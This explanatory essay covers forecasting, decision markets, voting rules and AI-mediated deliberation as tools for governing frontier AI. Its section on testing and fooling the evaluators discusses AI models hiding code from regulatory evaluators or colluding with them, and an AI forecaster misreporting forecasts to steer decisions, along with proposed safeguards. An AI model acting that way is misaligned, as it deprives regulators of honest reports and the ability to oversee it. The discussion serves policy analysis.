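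The gap between the two groups' forecasts in the tournament is large enough to change a government's best strategy. In the RAND model, a country gains 1.6 by accelerating alone. Suppose extinction would mean a loss of 100 and only acceleration could cause it. A government that accepts the experts' 3 percent faces an expected loss of 3, so it should hold back if it is more than 53 percent sure that its rival will too. A government that accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 percent expects to lose only 0.38, so it accelerates whatever its rival does. If the first government knows this, it accelerates as well.

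## Letting forecasts guide or trigger decisions

A government that accepts a forecast of catastrophe still needs conditional forecasts to decide what to do about it. These give the probability of an outcome if some other event or policy occurs. If forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent without a pause in development and 2 percent with one, the pause seems to lower the risk by 3 percentage points. Some economists want governments to use such comparisons as advice, or even to be bound by them. But conditional forecasts can lead a government to choose the wrong policy even when they are perfectly accurate.

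### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 30 percent chance expects to gain by buying below 30 cents or selling above it, so the price serves as a forecast. A decision market consists of one such market for each option. To decide on a pause, a government could open two markets in contracts that pay $1 if a catastrophe happens. The exchange would refund all trades in the first market if the government didn't pause, and all trades in the second if it did. The government would choose the option with the lower price.

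The economist Robin Hanson described decision markets in 1999 and later proposed "futarchy", a form of government built on them. In *Futarchy*, Hanson writes that people would vote on values but bet on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might include income, health and leisure. A proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly indicated that it would raise that measure. Hanson's main argument is that markets draw out what people know, because those who know little either don't bet or lose money. For example, betting markets have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts.

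No country governs itself by futarchy, but some blockchain organisations use it to decide on proposals. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few people may end up choosing the question and the values built into it. According to *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, people who submit proposals can push up the prices that favour them, so these organisations still need human reviewers.

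Bets on extinction have a more basic problem. Nobody would be left to collect, so a trader who expects extinction can't profit from being right, and the price would be too low. Some market designs pay out without anyone checking what happened, but *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these reward honesty only if all traders have the same prior beliefs, and people who disagree about AI risk plainly don't.

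### A helpful pause that looks harmful

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is highly dangerous. Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the danger is high and 1 percent if it is low. A pause halves the risk in both cases. The government has some information of its own, so it pauses 80 percent of the time if the danger is high and 10 percent of the time if the danger is low. Forecasters know all these numbers, but not whether the danger is high.

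| | Danger high | Danger low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this danger level and a pause | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| Chance of this danger level and no pause | 4% | 72% | 76% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 0.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 20% | 1% | |

Always pausing would carry a risk of 2.4 percent, half the 4.8 percent risk of never pausing. But two-thirds of pauses happen when the danger is high, so the risk given a pause is about 6.8 percent (two-thirds of 10 plus one-third of 0.5). Without a pause, the danger is high in only 4 cases out of 76, and the risk is 2 percent. Both forecasts are correct, yet a government that compared them would wrongly conclude that pausing more than triples the risk.

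The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this objection to conditional markets in the 2022 post *Prediction market does not imply causation*. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares such markets to studies of vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little, if at all.

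Hanson has long known about this problem, which he calls decision selection bias. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says it arises when someone bases a decision on information that came out after traders set the price. He considers the bias rare and avoidable. It would probably be common for an AI pause, though, because a government would be most likely to pause after learning something alarming that it couldn't publish.

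### Separating the pause from the danger

One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for high and low danger. Forecasters would then report 10 percent with a pause and 20 percent without one if the danger is high, and 0.5 and 1 percent if it is low. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes this remedy and its main drawback: the number of markets doubles with each yes-or-no condition added, so a government would need 1,024 pairs of markets for ten conditions. Somebody would also have to rule afterwards on whether the danger had been high, which might be impossible if nothing went wrong.

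Hanson would rather change the timing. He would let people who know what the government knows trade, and have the government decide at an announced time immediately afterwards. If officials knew that the danger was high, their trades would move the prices to about 10 cents with a pause and 20 cents without one, and the lower price would be a reason to pause. The government would have to either let officials profit from secret information or publish it.

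Bolton Bailey tested one of Dynomight's thought experiments with real traders. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pays $1 for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Everyone knew A was the better bet, but they also knew they would learn the truth about B a day before trading ended. They bid B far above A because they expected a refund if B turned out to be the bad coin. Prices were correct by the time trading ended. Hanson takes this as support for trading just before the decision, and suggests that a government unsure when it will decide could open a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

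*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would persist even if the market itself made the decision. Traders know different things, and a market that approves a bailout reveals that many of them expect a crisis. So each trader bets that times will be worse if there is a bailout, even if the bailout would help. Approving an AI pause would send much the same signal. Open disclosure before the vote would reduce the bias by giving traders more of the same information, but markets are most useful when information is scattered.

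There is little evidence from real organisations. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on how much customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Traders were much too optimistic about the features with low and middling market prices. They may have assumed that Ford would test only features with some merit, but confusion over how Ford would settle the bets could also explain their optimism.

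### Deciding by lot

Choosing at random makes the decision independent of the danger. If the government flipped a coin every time, forecasters would correctly put the risk at 2.4 percent with a pause and 4.8 percent without. If a coin decided only 5 percent of cases, the forecasts would still be 6.4 percent with a pause and 2.1 percent without. The pause would look harmful until the coin decided more than 60 percent of cases.

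A more efficient method is to let some bets count only when chance decides. *Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's posts, suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that a market has approved. A reader of the post pointed out that bets on what happens after a rejection would have to count only when the rejection was random. Forecasters in the pause example would then report a risk of 13.7 percent if the draw cancels a planned pause and 6.8 percent if the pause goes ahead, so the pause would correctly appear to halve the risk.

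But in this example, the cancelled pauses raise the average risk from 6.8 to 7.2 percent in cases where the government wants to pause. A government that feared a catastrophe would also have to carry on if a lottery cancelled its pause, and traders would have good reason to doubt that it would.

Rare random draws also make it cheap to manipulate the market. Suppose officials usually follow the prices, and bets count only in the 1 percent of cases decided by a random draw. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that a bad contractor could risk almost 160 times a contract's value propping up its own price and still expect a profit. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against it, because their bets would seldom count either. An AI company facing a costly pause would be in the contractor's position.

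Randomness is also necessary because experts could otherwise profit by misreporting what they know. Suppose a manager has to hire one of two programmers, and markets give A a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 percent chance. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70 percent and that B's figure is correct. The markets pay experts for improving a forecast, but only the forecast for the programmer who is hired can be scored. The expert can therefore earn money only if the manager hires A, and can make that happen by pretending that B is incompetent.

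This example comes from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had shown in 2010 that if a decision maker always picks the best-looking option, no scoring rule can make honesty each expert's best choice in such a market. Chen and colleagues proved that honesty requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. They divide the expert's usual reward by the probability of the option that was drawn, so a government may have to pay more if it leaves less to chance. If an improved forecast normally earns $1 million, the expert receives $20 million when an option with a 5 percent chance is drawn, and $100 million when the chance was 1 percent.

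Chen and colleagues accept that no manager could credibly promise to hire the slower programmer if a random draw selected them. In a later paper, Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a decision maker can avoid randomizing by asking a single expert to recommend an option. This gives up a market's main advantage, combining what many people know. For decisions about frontier AI, the best-informed expert would probably work for a company with a lot to lose.

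### A forecast that triggers a pause

A forecast can serve as an alarm even if it can't show which policy is best. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a system that would work as follows:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, from frontier AI models.
2. The evaluators can read every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. They run in a sealed environment that releases only probabilities, plus confidential explanations for the regulator.
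3. Each evaluator separately forecasts the chance of specified dangerous events within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans continue. One sample question asks whether a future model, deployed without stronger safeguards, will contribute to a biological incident that kills at least a million people.
4. A rule set in advance combines the forecasts into one headline number.
5. If that number crosses a threshold, the developer pauses work on more advanced models and human auditors investigate.
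6. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low enough for a fixed period.

This system could take effect before a model can do something dangerous, whereas if-then commitments based on capabilities take effect only once it can. It also includes a rule for ending a pause, which Anthropic's offer to pause with its rivals lacked. Because only probabilities leave the sealed environment, rivals would learn little about how to go faster.

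Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how each rule would change the risk. The evaluators forecast only what happens if work continues, which can show that some action is needed but not which one. Selection bias can also make these forecasts too reassuring. In the earlier example, the forecast without a pause was 2 percent, but never pausing carried a risk of 4.8 percent, so a threshold of 3 percent would not have triggered a pause. Inside access reduces this bias because the evaluators would know much of what the regulator knows. But the bias could remain in a 12-month forecast, because work would continue uninterrupted mostly in years when nothing alarming came up.

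### Where to set the threshold

Abaluck does not set a threshold, but gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year as a clear case for immediate action. A risk that high is far above the standards of other industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. A 10 percent chance of extinction would expose everyone to at least a thousand times that limit.

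The right threshold depends on the losses a pause causes and the losses it prevents. If a pause causes a loss of 1 unit, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 and a pause halves the risk, pausing is worthwhile when the risk is above 2 percent. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, pausing is worthwhile above 0.2 percent. Leading AI models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2050 still differ fivefold, which is too much for such fine distinctions.

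Combining different risks into one number is also difficult. Abaluck suggests that the headline number might be the highest of the separate risks. Ten independent risks of 2 percent each would then count as 2 percent, although the chance that at least one happens is about 18 percent. Using the highest number also makes false alarms more likely. If each of ten forecasts independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent.

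Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions about frontier AI without determining them, at least until the estimates become more reliable. They would use the estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They also warn that a strict limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Abaluck's independent evaluators would partly address this problem, because the company would no longer make the estimate itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the capability thresholds in use contain phrases, such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons, that aren't precise enough to enforce consistently.

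### Testing and fooling the evaluators

Abaluck would not let the evaluators trigger anything until they had proved themselves against human forecasters. They would predict things that happen often, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. They could also predict how well later models would do on tasks such as speeding up the training of a small AI model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made that training about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human.

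When Abaluck wrote in June 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as good as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. They have probably since caught up with superforecasters on short-term questions, and inside access should improve their forecasts further. But the 2022 tournament suggested that passing short-term tests does not show that an evaluator can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

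Letting a forecast trigger a decision makes some mistakes impossible to detect. If an evaluator gives a 15 percent chance of disaster and the regulator stops the work, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. An evaluator that greatly overestimates risk would therefore never have its worst errors scored. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the related question of what happens when a regulator greatly overestimates a catastrophe's probability or severity. In Abaluck's scheme, the human audit is the main protection against such overestimates, since auditors can look for the specific evidence behind an alarm.

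Developers would have a strong reason to hide evidence. Abaluck proposes audits of the records, heavy fines, the loss of permission to train or deploy models, and criminal charges for deliberate concealment. These would deter a company from deleting files if it thought it would probably get caught. It would be much harder to stop researchers from discussing sensitive results in person without writing them down.

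The AI models under study might also hide code from the evaluators or make deals with them. To prevent this, Abaluck would use evaluators of different origins, keep their identities secret from the developers, and alert the regulator to any communication between the two sides. But only a few companies make models good enough to serve as evaluators, so models with similar training might share blind spots even without a deal.

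An evaluator could steer decisions even without colluding with anyone. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that an AI system asked to forecast the results of several options can influence which one people choose by misreporting some of its forecasts, as the dishonest expert did with the programmers. This danger would grow if regulators, besides using the evaluators for the alarm, also asked them which safeguards to impose.

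On balance, the forecasts are better suited to triggering an audit than an automatic pause. A false alarm would then take up some of the company's time and cost the regulator some money, and the audit would provide evidence on whether the evaluator had been right.

### Paying for markets on AI's effects

Public markets could supply forecasts on a much wider range of questions, if enough people traded on them. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) calls for AI companies, other large technology companies and philanthropists to pay for markets on employment, wages and AI capabilities. One contract's payout might depend on whether official statistics show employment in a certain occupation below a given level in five years. Governments could use the prices to plan retraining, and students could use them to choose careers.

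Such markets rarely develop by themselves, partly because long-term bets tie up money. Suppose a five-year contract costs 55 cents and a trader thinks it has a 60 percent chance of paying $1. The trader expects to gain 9 percent over the five years, but the money would earn about 22 percent at 4 percent annual interest. As a result, few people trade, and prices remain unreliable. A sponsor can change this by paying people to post offers to buy and sell, which makes it easier for informed traders to enter and leave. Fradkin and colleagues don't know how much sponsorship would be enough.

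They give four requirements for a good contract: anyone can check the outcome, the statistics stay comparable until the contract ends, no trader can move the outcome, and enough people care about it. A contract on whether AI "caused" job losses fails the first requirement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. The markets would therefore forecast employment without showing how much of any change in it was due to AI or which policy would help.

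It also matters who sponsors the markets. One reader of the proposal warned that if a few big sponsors with similar views dominate the trading, the price may look authoritative without containing any new information. AI companies would also be tempted to sponsor questions that make their products look safe or impressive. It would help to have a mix of sponsors and to have someone independent choose the questions. *Prediction Markets and AI Diffusion* suggests a cheaper alternative, in which AI systems simulate markets on any question that interests people.

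### A trial in 2023

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that used conditional forecasts to compare AI policies. The institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause on leading AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists took part, but only five or six answered each question on average. The table gives some of their median forecasts.

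| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents improve themselves by rewriting the software around their models | No limits on access to models | 90% |
| The same | Limits on access | 67% |
| The same | Limits on access and export controls on models | 60% |
| The US restricts computing power for training by 2025 | No moderate AI catastrophe first | 10% |
| The same | A moderate AI catastrophe first | 30% |

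The limits on access would have stopped AI agents from calling on models to improve themselves, and the export controls would have made it illegal to publish the most powerful models openly. The participants gave an 80 percent chance of a "moderate" catastrophe by 2030, defined as any disaster that led a senior official of one of five major powers to express concern publicly.

Metaculus concluded that limits on access could have a large effect, but the participants' other answers suggest a smaller one. They gave a 7 percent chance of limits on access by 2027, and a 5 percent chance of both limits and export controls. By their forecasts, then, limits would usually come with export controls. For the 67 and 60 percent forecasts to be consistent, the chance of self-improvement with limits alone would have to be about 85 percent, only 5 points below the chance without limits. This calculation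 is rough, because medians from a few people needn't be exactly consistent. It still shows how easily readers of a conditional forecast can credit one policy with the effects of another.

The workshop was more useful for judging what was politically likely. Participants gave a 16 percent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 making each country's large training runs transparent to the other, and a 50 percent chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to limiting development or deployment before 2027. The forecasts on computing restrictions suggested that advocates should have proposals ready for the aftermath of an accident. Metaculus described the numbers as having low to moderate resilience, and its report gives no example of a policymaker using them.

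### Whether anyone acts on forecasts

Governments have tried prediction markets for decades with little lasting effect on policy. The American defence research agency DARPA explored a market on geopolitical risks but dropped it in 2003 after political criticism, according to *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025). Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have experimented with small internal markets.

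Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) gives the most detailed assessment of what has happened since commercial markets grew large. Its author, formerly Metaculus's chief technology officer, now runs a company that sells AI forecasts. The article classifies thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest platforms, and finds many accurate prices but little evidence that anyone uses them to make decisions. Metaculus had produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact". It had also tried conditional markets on policies, but decision makers didn't adopt them.

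No hospital system or public health agency seems to have used the forecasts from Kalshi's early markets on coronavirus cases and vaccinations, though experts had asked for regular questions of this kind. Each market attracted only about $8,000. One gave a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and a week later the Omicron variant arrived and they did. Markets on AI have attracted $25 million, but according to Asterisk their quality is too low to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. Many are only about which company will have the top-ranked model within days or weeks.

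The best evidence of real use comes from markets on war and other fast-moving risks. Asterisk counts 2,821 of these markets, with $3.8 billion in trades, and names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war. Journalists also quote the prices, so officials may see them without visiting a betting site. But a story usually has to be big already to attract enough traders, so these markets are better at tracking known dangers than at discovering new ones.

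The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency* credits movements in prediction markets with influencing Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024. That influence is hard to establish because his disastrous debate performance alarmed both bettors and party leaders.

Supporters have several explanations for this disappointing record. Scott Alexander, who once predicted that large, accurate markets would revolutionise society, wrote in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026 that such markets now exist but "I don't feel revolutionized". He thinks markets are worst at the most useful questions, which are long-range, conditional or hard to settle. The *Asterisk* article predicts that chatbots will do better, because they can explain a forecast and answer follow-up questions. That would make forecasts easier to use, but officials could still ignore the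 ones they find inconvenient.

A more sceptical view is that better forecasts don't necessarily make the world safer, even when people use them. A reply to *Proposal liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting* points out that better forecasts may mostly help whoever needs information for short-term advantage. A company could use a forecast of a rival's release date to speed up its own release. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) adds that people can start coordinating around a market price before the market forecasts well, because prices become authoritative faster than they become accurate. A thinly traded market on whether China will race could therefore influence American policy even if its price contained little information.

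Anthropic's declaration that it had met its research threshold is the closest an AI company has come to basing a decision on a forecast. The declaration relied partly on expectations about future models, but it was the company's judgement about its own products, and nobody has published a scored forecast behind it.

A forecaster at Sentinel, a group that watches for large-scale catastrophes, argues that decision makers should say in advance which decisions a forecast will affect. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes putting $1 million behind each of 100 questions about AI on Polymarket and linking trusted forecasts to emergency funds. A donor might set aside $100 million for the response to an AI-enabled cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage, and release money as the forecast probability of such an attack reaches 5, 50 and 75 percent.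 Such a fund avoids much of the difficulty of an automatic pause. A false alarm would waste some money but wouldn't stop anyone's research, and a donor could set one up without the consent of an AI company or a government.

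## Voting rules, public deliberation and AI mediators

A government can use forecasts to estimate what a pause would probably do, but forecasts don't measure whether people want one. Hanson's futarchy leaves that question to a vote on values. Rivals who negotiate also need terms that each side prefers to no deal. Voting theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and its best-known theorems prove limits on what any voting rule can do. Newer methods use software, including AI, to map what large groups think and draft statements that their members can accept.

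### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Suppose three governments vote on whether to pause AI development, limit its speed or race.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Pause | Limit | Race |
| Government B | Limit | Race | Pause |
| Government C | Race | Pause | Limit |

C might think a pause is easier to verify than a limit. Two of the three prefer a pause to a limit, two prefer a limit to a race, and two prefer a race to a pause. No option beats both others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

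The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule based only on rankings can produce a consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings while also meeting three modest conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

Arrow's theorem matters less if everyone places the options on the same scale from strict to lax and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Government C doesn't fit this pattern because it prefers both extremes to the middle. A voting rule can also take into account how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out.

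Voters may also lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if three or more options can win, any voting rule that leaves nothing to chance and has no dictator will sometimes reward a false vote. Suppose five committee members each vote for one option, and a tie for first place means the race continues. Two vote to race and two to pause. The fifth likes a speed limit best and a race least. If the fifth votes honestly for the limit, the other two options tie and the race continues, so the fifth does better by voting for the pause.

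The fifth member had to know how the others would vote, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a voter would benefit from lying. It also doesn't apply when there are only two options, or when everyone's preferences fit the strict-to-lax scale and the rule picks the median favourite.

A third theorem, which Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983, concerns bargains between two parties. Suppose one state (the buyer) might pay another (the seller) to delay a project. The delay's cost to the seller and its value to the buyer could each be anything from 0 to $10 billion, with every value equally likely, and each state knows only its own figure. The seller has reason to exaggerate its cost, and the buyer to understate its benefit. If taking part is voluntary and no outsider contributes money, no procedure can guarantee that the two states will make every deal that would benefit both.

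Under the best procedure available, the two states agree only if the delay is worth at least $2.5 billion more to the buyer than it costs the seller. They miss 44 percent of the worthwhile deals but still get 84 percent of the possible gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable. Better information can remove the problem. If everyone knows that the delay costs the seller at most $4 billion and is worth at least $6 billion to the buyer, a fixed price of $5 billion always works. Inspectors and forecasters can therefore help rivals reach a deal by narrowing the range of plausible values.

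### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed in the 2010s, lets people show how much they care about an issue. Everyone gets the same budget of credits to spend across several issues. The cost of votes on an issue is the number of votes squared, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Since each extra vote costs more than the last, someone who cares three times as much about an issue will buy roughly three times as many votes on it.

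Suppose ten people vote on whether to require outside testing of AI models. Seven are mildly against it and spend 4 credits each, which buys 2 votes per person and 14 in total. Three are strongly in favour and spend 36 credits each, which buys 6 votes per person and 18 in total. The requirement passes, although it would have lost an ordinary vote by seven to three.

The same arithmetic makes the system easy to cheat. A supporter with 36 credits can buy 6 votes. If she splits the credits evenly among four false accounts, she can buy 3 votes with the 9 credits in each, for a total of 12. With 36 accounts she gets 36 votes, even if the false accounts bring no credits of their own. She could get the same 36 votes by colluding with 35 people who don't care about the issue and would each cast one vote for her side.

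Quadratic voting is therefore safer where the organisers know every voter. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it in 2019 to rank spending bills. An open online vote on AI would be much harder to protect, because software can now register accounts and write convincing comments for them.

### Asking the public about AI

On Polis, an online platform, people write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that all the groups support. Suppose 800 participants form one group and 200 form another. A statement with 90 percent support in the large group and 20 percent in the small one has 76 percent support overall. A second statement has 70 percent support in both groups. Polis would highlight the second as common ground, although fewer people agree with it.

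More than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish national consultation run on Polis in 2024, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). Polis handles that many people easily because it mostly counts votes. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does little with the reasons behind those votes.

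Anthropic used Polis in 2023 to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers turned the results into a "constitution" and trained an experimental language model to follow it. Anthropic kept control of the constitution for its commercial models, though it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

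OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise that extended beyond the United States. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers by OpenAI's own rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time, and differed most over political and sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the changes the exercise suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't check with the participants that the proposed changes matched what the participants had meant.

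Governments have asked broader questions. From 7 May to 2 July 2026, California invited all residents to answer a questionnaire about AI and work (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). The state then chose some participants by lottery for small online discussions. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting safety rules, according to a summary of the resulting report (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). The report will "help guide" policy but is not binding.

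In November 2026, a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 European Union countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. AI was one of the panel's topics. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the recommendations will inform the Commission's work, so they aren't binding.

### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

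Polls and maps of opinion still leave someone to write a text that people can agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, gave this job to an AI system at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A discussion takes about 15 minutes:

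1. About five people privately write short opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner.
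6. The system uses the criticisms to write and select new drafts, and the participants vote again.

Arrow's theorem also applies to the simulated election. The designers chose a rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but the rule violates one of Arrow's conditions because adding a third draft can change which of two others the group ranks higher.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, a sixth member acted as mediator. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced diplomat. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two-thirds of the time.

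Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points after a discussion, equivalent to one person in every five groups changing sides. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. No such change occurred when people only read one another's opinions. But groups also moved closer together when they preferred a human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than AI. The AI mediator's clearest advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds instead of minutes.

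The machine also gave weight to dissenting views. In groups that disagreed, the minority averaged 29 percent of members, and its views had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent after the criticisms. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine issues. Support for making asylum easier, for example, rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the machine can't check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on an inaccurate statement.

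For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that 1,000 people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and finally for everyone. People could check the statements at each stage. Without these checks, a statement for 1,000 people might be too bland to be useful or include opinions that nobody held. The system might also misrepresent people who write in non-standard English, because language models can be worse at predicting their preferences.

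The 2024 paper mentions contract negotiations and conflict resolution as possible uses, but its experiments covered neither. Negotiators have more reason than ordinary citizens to misstate their positions. If a government falsely wrote that it would reject any limit on its own research, the machine would look for drafts that fit that false position.

### Trials since 2024

Later trials have mostly tested AI at other points in a discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that helped them think about their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those of people who had reflected alone or not at all. The gain was modest but was largest in groups that disagreed.

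The British think tank Demos began a field trial on social care, rather than AI, in the London borough of Camden. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that over 1,200 residents gave their priorities, and 41 of them, randomly chosen to reflect the borough, then met online. Several disliked the audio-only discussions, and Demos concluded that seeing one another is key to building relationships. Participants in the Habermas Machine never speak to each other, which may encourage honesty but does little to build the trust that people may need to carry out an agreement.

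*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) adds that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read and write, however fast the mediator is, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but people who took no part in the discussion would have less reason to change their minds or accept the result.

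### What AI models advise rivals to do

AI systems can also negotiate for one side. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances that nobody enforces, and scored more than twice the human average. These games showed that an AI system could bargain well for itself, but not that it would seek the best result for all sides.

*GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, tests the latter with 1,535 scenarios based on a database of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Each of 15 models made the decisions for both sides. Across all the scenarios, including some easier coordination games, the models chose the jointly better action 61 percent of the time. The table shows how much this rate varied.

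| | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast scored lowest and Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest. More capable models weren't consistently more cooperative. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the test, so the averages may be out of date. The spread in scores is still concerning, because two ministers could get opposite advice by consulting different companies' models.

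The wording of the question also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of jointly better choices fell by about 11 percentage points. When they reduced the prisoner's dilemma to its payoffs, with no story, models chose the selfish equilibrium 91 percent of the time. An adviser who turns a crisis into a payoff table may therefore get more aggressive advice from an AI model.

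The researchers then told six of the models about arrangements meant to help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side had the largest effect, raising the share of jointly better choices from 62 to about 93 percent. Binding contracts added only 3 percentage points on average. In the game of chicken, mutual disasters rose from 6 percent of games to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages, because a model that predicted the other side would give way often did not give way itself.

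A mediator can help two sides in a game of chicken. With the earlier payoffs, two sides that choose at random average 2 each, and both race a quarter of the time. A mediator could instead pick at random among three outcomes: both hold back, only A races, or only B races. It would then tell each side only what that side should do. A side told to race knows that the other will hold back, so it gets 4 by complying. A side told to hold back knows that the other is equally likely to race or hold back, so it expects 2 whether it complies or not. Neither side gains by disobeying, and if both comply, they average about 2.67 each and never race at the same time.

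No recommendation can make cooperation the better choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the other side does. Yet the models' average with a mediator was so high that they must often have cooperated in that game too. They may have been following what looked like an instruction, which a rival government would have no reason to do.

### The risk of a persuasive mediator

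A system that knows what each person would accept could also push people towards the result its owner wants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems changed opinions on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, though the debaters had chosen and researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

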